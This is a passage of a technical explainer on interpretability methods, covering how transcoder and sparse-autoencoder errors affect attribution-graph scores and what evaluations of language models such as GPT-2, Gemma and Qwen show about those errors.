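Per-layer transcoders lengthen paths further when a model repeats or amplifies the same information. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up only of latents for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder replaces them with first-layer latents that write to all later layers. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, they report an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

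Prompt length has a less direct effect. In a longer prompt, information may pass through several intermediate tokens before it reaches the last one, which adds steps. Later tokens may also be harder to reconstruct, as Gao and colleagues found for SAEs. Neither effect is inevitable, since the answer to a long prompt can depend only on its last few words.

Limiting the size of a graph can have a stronger effect. Hanna and Ameisen trace the inputs of only the most influential latents, up to 7,500 per graph. In Qwen 3 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an average of 44 active latents per token at one layer. If the other 35 layers are similar, each token adds about 1,600 latents, and a five-token prompt exceeds the limit. Ameisen and colleagues use a similar procedure for long prompts and treat latents they haven't yet traced as errors while they choose which to trace next. If untraced latents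 also count as errors in the final score, a longer prompt will score lower even if the transcoder reconstructs it equally well.

### Comparing scores between studies

For 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, Shabalin and Piotrowski report a replacement score of 0.49, and Zhuo and colleagues report 0.617 for their best transcoder. These scores are not enough to conclude that a cross-layer transcoder with 10 active latents per layer explains more than per-layer transcoders with around 44.

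However, the first figure is a median and the second an average, and the prompts differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski used short passages from the Pile, while Zhuo and colleagues used a mixture of web text, reasoning traces and instruction data. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder was trained on the same mixture, so its test prompts resembled its training data.

The graphs can also start from different outputs. Zhuo and colleagues trace back from the single most likely token. Hanna and Ameisen include enough tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and subtract the average output direction of all tokens from each included token's direction. Without this subtraction, latents or errors that raise every logit equally would count as influential, even though they don't change the probabilities.

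Studies that use the same formula can still treat negative edges differently. Ameisen and colleagues mention that one can set them to zero instead of taking their absolute values. In the earlier example with contributions of +10, −10 and +1, setting them to zero would raise the error's share from 5% to 9%.

Scores are safer to compare within one study than across studies, provided the prompts, outputs and pruning rules stay the same. Even then, researchers should report the number of active latents and the average path length with the scores. Otherwise, a dictionary can appear to explain more just because it has more nodes or shorter paths.

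### Why a small error share doesn't establish the mechanism

Adding the errors back guarantees that the graph's output matches the model's, so this agreement isn't evidence that the graph describes the right computation. A better test is to change something inside the model and check whether the graph predicts the effects. The graph may predict them wrongly because it holds the error vectors constant, when the real errors would change with their inputs.

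Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the 18-layer model and to its replacement model, with the error terms held constant. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably in later layers. The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones, although their graphs had better replacement and completeness scores.

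Cross-layer transcoders didn't have a clear advantage in this test either. Their cosine similarities were much like those of per-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders had lower squared error after one layer, but their error accumulated slightly faster. A higher replacement score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better account of how the model responds to changes.

The short paths of a cross-layer transcoder may misrepresent the model. If the original model amplifies information about Copenhagen step by step, a graph that jumps from the first layer to the last omits those steps. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, the final layer has an average of only 0.9 active latents of its own. Earlier latents supply most of the reconstruction of that layer's output, although the original layer computes its output from its own input. Such shortcuts raise the replacement score because they give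 paths fewer chances to reach an error node.

A graph can also omit the crucial step even when little of its attribution comes from error nodes, because the method takes attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, it predicts "Sally". The graph contains direct edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction, so it can score well on both measures, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. The graph also omits latents that stayed inactive because others suppressed them, even when their absence determined the answer.

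People also may not understand the influence that passes through latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each latent that seemed to mean "say 'during'" must therefore have represented something narrower, and labelling it incorrectly would not change the graph's scores.

The graphs still contain useful information about which latents affect which. When Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Direct effects will almost always agree in such tests, because the graph uses the model's own linear connections. Effects that pass through chains of several latents are a more informative test of the predictions.

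Researchers can still find part of the mechanism when the error share is large. The public transcoders for Qwen 3 14B have the lowest replacement score in the table, yet Hanna and Ameisen confirmed with interventions that the model's latents for planned words affect whether it chooses "a" or "an". Switching these latents off made "an" less likely where it was correct. When a model had failed to choose "an", making the latents five times stronger helped. The effects were much weaker when the researchers prevented other latents from responding, as we would expect if the planned word acts through latents that promote "a" or "an".

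### What the error nodes contain

An average error share can hide prompts on which the graph fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they could not trace the input to the latents associated with refusal. They point out that the transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Poor reconstruction is therefore unsurprising, and a high error share on such a prompt is weak evidence of dense computation.

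Dense computation should instead cause error nodes to have influence on ordinary text, across most tokens and in the same layers from prompt to prompt. Researchers could check this with existing graphs by recording the error nodes' share of influence for each layer and token. However, error could also spread over most tokens if enough rare features were missing from the dictionary.

They could also split each error node into two parts. If a linear map from the MLP layer's input predicts some of the error, they can trace that part back through the map to earlier latents and tokens, as with the linear channel of a skip transcoder. Only the nonlinear part would still lack incoming edges. If paths through the linear map counted as free of error, the replacement score would rise even if nobody could interpret the map.

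## Does the model use what the dictionary misses?

Deleting the dictionary error from a running model usually makes its predictions worse, and there are two possible reasons. Later layers may need information that the error contains, such as features the dictionary hasn't learned or the sum of many small contributions. Or they may work badly because the reconstruction alone is unlike any activation they received during training. Only the first reason would mean that the model uses what the dictionary misses. Nearly all experiments on this question use SAEs on the residual stream.

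### Random changes of the same size

We can judge how harmful an error is by comparing it with a random change of the same size. Wes Gurnee did this in 2024 for SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Measured by KL divergence, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in random directions. He called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later confirmed the gap with several SAEs.

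Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Errors building up across tokens didn't either, since the ratio was almost always above 2 even when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. For SAEs on the output of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. A smaller ratio is plausible there because an attention reconstruction replaces the output of only one layer.

However, the result depends on what counts as a random direction. For a small change δ to the activation, the effect on the predictions is approximately

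KL ≈ ½·δᵀ·F·δ

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Suppose the predictions are equally sensitive to 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and don't depend on the rest. A uniformly random direction has on average 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length in those 50 dimensions. An SAE error with 14% to 29% of its squared length there would produce the whole gap that Gurnee found.

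An SAE error could easily have that much. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and later layers probably respond mostly to the directions in which activations vary. Almost any perturbation that resembles part of a real activation should therefore disrupt the model more than uniform noise does.

### A baseline made from other activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that uniform noise is a poor baseline. They moved activations near the start of GPT-2 small towards random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The output was much more sensitive to these moves than to moves in uniformly random directions.

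They also found what they call activation plateaus. Rotating a real activation by up to about 40° barely changed the output, but rotating an artificial activation changed the output immediately. They suggest that the model suppresses small amounts of noise around real activations.

Lee and Heimersheim then identified a flaw in this baseline. The direction from the original activation x to another activation x′ is x′ − x, so moving along it also removes some of x. They found that directions containing −x change the output more than directions without it. Their improved baseline uses the difference between two unrelated activations, x₁ − x₂, neither of them x.

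Compared with this baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, reconstructions had nearly the same average KL as the baseline across a range of L0 values. At other layers the two were generally closer than before, though how much closer varied considerably. Artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones gave almost the same result, so most of the original gap seems to come from the directions in which activations vary.

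Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the results when they describe both studies as finding that the effect disappears with a better baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel's experiments concern activations in general, not SAE errors, and Heimersheim has since added a note saying he is less confident in their result about sensitive directions. Lee and Heimersheim did test SAE errors, but the differences between layers remain unexplained.

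SAE errors do considerably more damage than uniform noise of the same size, and this part of Gurnee's claim still holds. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations, x₁ − x₂, is also a sum of features, some added and some removed. An error that does as much damage as this difference is not harmless. But a Gaussian vector with the right covariance does similar damage without containing any features of the text, so we can't tell from the size of the damage whether the error contains information the model needs.

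Some errors do much less damage. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, generally have high reconstruction error but low KL. Lee and Heimersheim moved layer-6 activations along these SAEs' error directions and found that KL stayed low up to a distance of about 50, then rose sharply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. So a dictionary can leave a large error in directions that matter little for the output, much as pruned neurons in MLP layers can have high FVU and low KL.

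### Adding back part of the error

Engels and colleagues tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model differently. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they inserted the reconstruction plus one part of the error and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered. Each part recovered performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more than expected.

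The nonlinear error affects later layers, since adding it back would otherwise have recovered nothing. But we'd expect proportional recovery from almost any way of dividing the error. Least squares makes the nonlinear error uncorrelated with x, and therefore with the linear error. If the loss grows with the squared size of the error and the model is equally sensitive to all the directions involved, two uncorrelated parts contribute to the damage in proportion to their shares of the squared error. A useful control would be to divide the error into two uncorrelated parts at random and compare their effects.

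Recovering performance also doesn't imply that the model computed anything the dictionary missed. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a feature of strength 5 as 6. The error then contains −1 along the feature's direction. Adding it back improves the predictions by correcting the SAE's mistake, even though the model has no separate component of −1 that later layers use. This matters most for the nonlinear error, which Engels and colleagues think consists mainly of such mistakes.

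Dense contributions can end up in both parts, as the earlier threshold examples showed, so this test can't isolate them. For an MLP layer, researchers could instead add the summed contributions of the weakest neurons to a transcoder's output. They could then compare any improvement with the effect of adding the corresponding sum from an unrelated token, to check that it depends on what those neurons computed for the current token. The two sums would have the same statistics on average, but only the first would contain information about the current text.

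### Deleting errors in a grammar task

Experiments on specific tasks can test more directly what the error contains. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, a forerunner of the attribution graphs discussed earlier. They used separate SAEs for each layer's residual stream, attention output and MLP output, and gave each SAE's error its own node.

One of their tasks is subject-verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model should continue with a plural verb such as "go", while after "The girl that the assistants hate" it should continue with "goes". The score m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. To test a circuit, researchers replace every node outside it with the node's average over all prompts and calculate

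faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the score when every node has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, reproduced part of this work on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs. In their preliminary results, as in those of Marks and colleagues, removing the residual-stream error nodes does far more damage than removing the MLP and attention error nodes.

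Much of the difference may arise because a residual-stream error can contain content from many layers, while an MLP error concerns only one. The model may still use what the MLP errors contain, but their milder effect means that the damage from residual-stream errors is a poor guide to how much damage a transcoder's errors would do, especially since these MLP dictionaries were also SAEs rather than transcoders.

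The team also found that average faithfulness can be misleading. When the full model is unsure of the answer, the denominator is near zero, so a small difference can produce an extreme value. For example, scores of 0.7 for the circuit, 0.5 for the full model and 0.4 for an empty circuit give a faithfulness of 3. The team kept about 16,400 of roughly 50,500 prompts, those where the full model scored above 4.

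For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this reduced average faithfulness from 0.833 to 0.526. On the remaining prompts, the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely the other half. These figures measure the performance of the whole circuit, not the contribution of its error nodes. But they show that an apparently good circuit can leave out much of the computation the model relies on for prompts it answers correctly.

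### Missing information or an unfamiliar input?

On the filtered prompts, the team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 of the most important latents around layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

This fits the team's suggestion that the errors in earlier layers contain intermediate steps that the SAEs don't capture, including steps in computing the layer-18 latent for a plural subject. But restoring that latent would help just as much if the layers that compute it had failed because their input was out of distribution. The experiment shows that most of the damage passes through a small set of later latents, but it can't show why those latents went wrong.

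Patching gives better evidence that the errors contain information the dictionary misses. Researchers run the model on a prompt with a singular subject but replace one error with its value from the matching plural prompt. Patching residual-stream errors this way shifted the model towards the plural verb. If the errors only kept the activations looking normal, an error from a similar prompt should work about as well as the original and should not shift the model towards the plural verb.

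So the errors contain some information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and later layers respond to it. This information could come from a feature the dictionary already has. If the SAE has a latent for plural subjects but reconstructs the feature at only 90% of its strength, the error contains the other 10%, and patching the error would also favour the plural verb. One error node, at layer 24, had the opposite effect, which suggests that the errors don't all play the same role.

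Other results fit the out-of-distribution explanation better. Averaging the errors in eight consecutive layers did more damage than averaging sets of latents with a larger estimated total effect on the answer. The damage was greatest in layers 11 to 18, where faithfulness fell to about 0.3. The estimates measure the effect of small changes towards the other prompt's values, so damage well beyond the estimate may come from disrupting the activations in some other way. However, models often compensate when researchers remove one component, and the team considers these comparisons too noisy to be conclusive.

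In a similar test on shorter runs of layers, setting the errors to zero did more damage than replacing them with their averages. The average error keeps whatever all the prompts have in common. This could be information about the task, such as the position of the relative clause, or it could just be a component of every activation that later layers depend on.

A simple out-of-distribution explanation doesn't account for every result. When the team set the errors to zero and then restored 100 latents at layers 16 to 19, faithfulness reached 1.0, better than when the errors were set to their average. Zeroing should move the activations further from normal than averaging does, so we'd expect recovery to be harder. The team found this surprising and had no explanation for it.

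Sums of latents seem to differ from real activations in ways that affect the model. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial activations from SAE latents in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). Giving the latents realistic statistics and geometry made these activations behave more like real ones, but they still lacked the plateaus. They could be missing something in the SAE error, or the right combination of latents, since an arbitrary combination may correspond to no possible text.

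The evidence supports a mixture of the two explanations for this task, but not any particular proportions. A natural next step would be to patch or remove the linear and nonlinear errors separately, as the forum commenter proposed. If removing the nonlinear error caused most of the damage but patching it had little effect on the choice of verb, this would favour the out-of-distribution explanation. If patching the linear error changed the verb, we could measure how many dimensions the relevant part occupied. One or two dimensions would suggest an ordinary feature that the SAE reconstructs badly, while hundreds would be more consistent with dense computation.

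### Information that probes can read

Researchers can also test what information the error contains by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property of the text from it. The AI Safety Camp team did this with statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine". Their probes could predict from the error whether a statement was true, and could also detect arbitrary combinations of properties, such as whether exactly one of two held.

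Switching to regularised logistic regression improved accuracy overall, and probes on the original activation were the most accurate. Before that change, probes on the error had seemed more accurate than probes on either the reconstruction or the original activation. This was probably a training artefact, because the error has about half the norm of the activation and the optimiser was sensitive to the scale of its inputs.

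A probe can succeed on an SAE's error even when the reconstruction contains the same information. For example, if the SAE reconstructs a feature at 90% strength, a probe may be able to read the feature from both the reconstruction and the error. Probes on the reconstruction test more directly what the dictionary loses.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, used such probes both to measure SAEs and to train them. Let X be a matrix with one activation per row, n the number of rows, and y a list of target values for a probe. The predictions of the best linear probe with a penalty λ on its weights are K_X·y, where

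K_X = X·(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹·Xᵀ

If X̂ contains the reconstructions, the information lost about a target y is ‖K_X·y − K_X̂·y‖². Deshpande averages this quantity over random targets and adds the result to the usual reconstruction loss.

This measure weights weak directions differently from FVU. Deshpande analyses a simpler problem in which a reconstruction keeps a limited number of directions and drops the rest. Dropping a direction adds an amount proportional to s to the squared error and (s/(1 + s))² to the probe loss, where s is the direction's variance in units of the probe's penalty. Losing a direction with s = 100 therefore adds 100 times as much squared error as losing one with s = 1, but only about four times as much probe loss. So a dictionary can lose readable information by dropping directions that hardly affect its FVU. Extremely weak directions add little to the probe loss, because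 the penalty makes them hard for a probe to use. Losing one with s = 0.01 adds only about 1/2,500 as much as losing one with s = 1.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new SAEs lost 10.6% to 11.4% less probe information than ordinary SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error and a similar L0. This confirms that two dictionaries with the same FVU can miss different information. The improvement was an average, and the ordinary SAE was clearly better for about 9% of random targets.

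Results were mixed when the model itself used the new SAEs' reconstructions. On ordinary web text, these reconstructions had a KL 1% to 3% lower than those from the ordinary SAEs. But on a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new SAEs' reconstructions. Deshpande points out that a newly trained probe can adapt to changes that the model's later layers can't. For example, rotating every activation in the same way would leave the probe loss at zero, but the later layers would no longer read the right directions.

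Probes can help locate information the dictionary misses, but we need interventions to find out whether the model uses it. The team tried to make the model answer "True" or "False" by changing its activations along a direction from a probe. This was less effective when the probe was trained on the dictionary's error than when it was trained on the full activation.

### Holding the error fixed

When researchers test a circuit by changing one latent, they often hold the dictionary error at its original value. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows that this can go wrong even when the predicted latents are accurate. If x is the activation after a change and Δ stands for the difference from its original value, then

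Δx = Δ(reconstruction) + Δ(error)

Holding the error fixed leaves out the last term, so the activation researchers insert would be wrong by Δ(error) even if they knew the new value of every latent exactly.

This term can be large when a TopK dictionary swaps one latent for another. Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths 1.01 and 1.00, and only one latent can be active. The reconstruction contains the first feature and the error contains the second. If a slight intervention changes the strengths to 1.00 and 1.01, the reconstruction then contains the second feature and the error contains the first.

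| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| True activation after the change | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| New reconstruction plus old error | 0.00 | 2.01 |

The true activation has barely changed, but the one with the fixed error has lost the first feature and counts the second twice.

Li found that such swaps are common. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, removing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The change calculated from the swapped latents alone was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation, and the change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

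Li then compared two methods of predicting the latents after an intervention. An ordinary attribution graph treats the set of active latents as fixed, while Li's margin graph calculates which latents become active or inactive. For Pythia 70M, the margin graph reduced the median error in the predicted latents from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

But when Li inserted these predictions into the model with the old dictionary error, the more accurate latents gave worse predictions of the effect on subject-verb agreement. The table shows the average error in the predicted change in logit difference over 4,893 interventions.

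| Prediction | Average mistake |
|---|---|
| Attribution graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Predicting a chain of effects across two layers was also unreliable. When Li converted the effect on the middle layer into latents and held the dictionary error fixed, the relative error in the third layer's latents was 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Following the change through the residual stream, without converting it into latents, reduced the relative error to 0.053. The activation therefore contained nearly all the information needed to predict the third layer's response, but holding the dictionary error fixed removed most of it.

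So the error has to change for the model to respond correctly, but this doesn't make it a separate store of information. Much of its change may come from ordinary features crossing the cutoff, whose directions the dictionary already contains. In two ReLU SAEs, which don't limit the number of active latents and let each one fade smoothly to zero, the latents that switched on or off accounted for a change only 0.045 times as large as the change in the activation.

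A TopK transcoder has the same kind of cutoff, so the fixed errors in its attribution graphs could cause similar mistakes. The size of the problem may differ, because a transcoder's latents depend on the MLP layer's input while its error concerns the output. Researchers could measure it by recalculating the transcoder error after each intervention and checking how much of the change in error lies along the write directions of latents that entered or left the top k. Any remaining change would come from something other than these swaps, possibly dense computation in the MLP layer.
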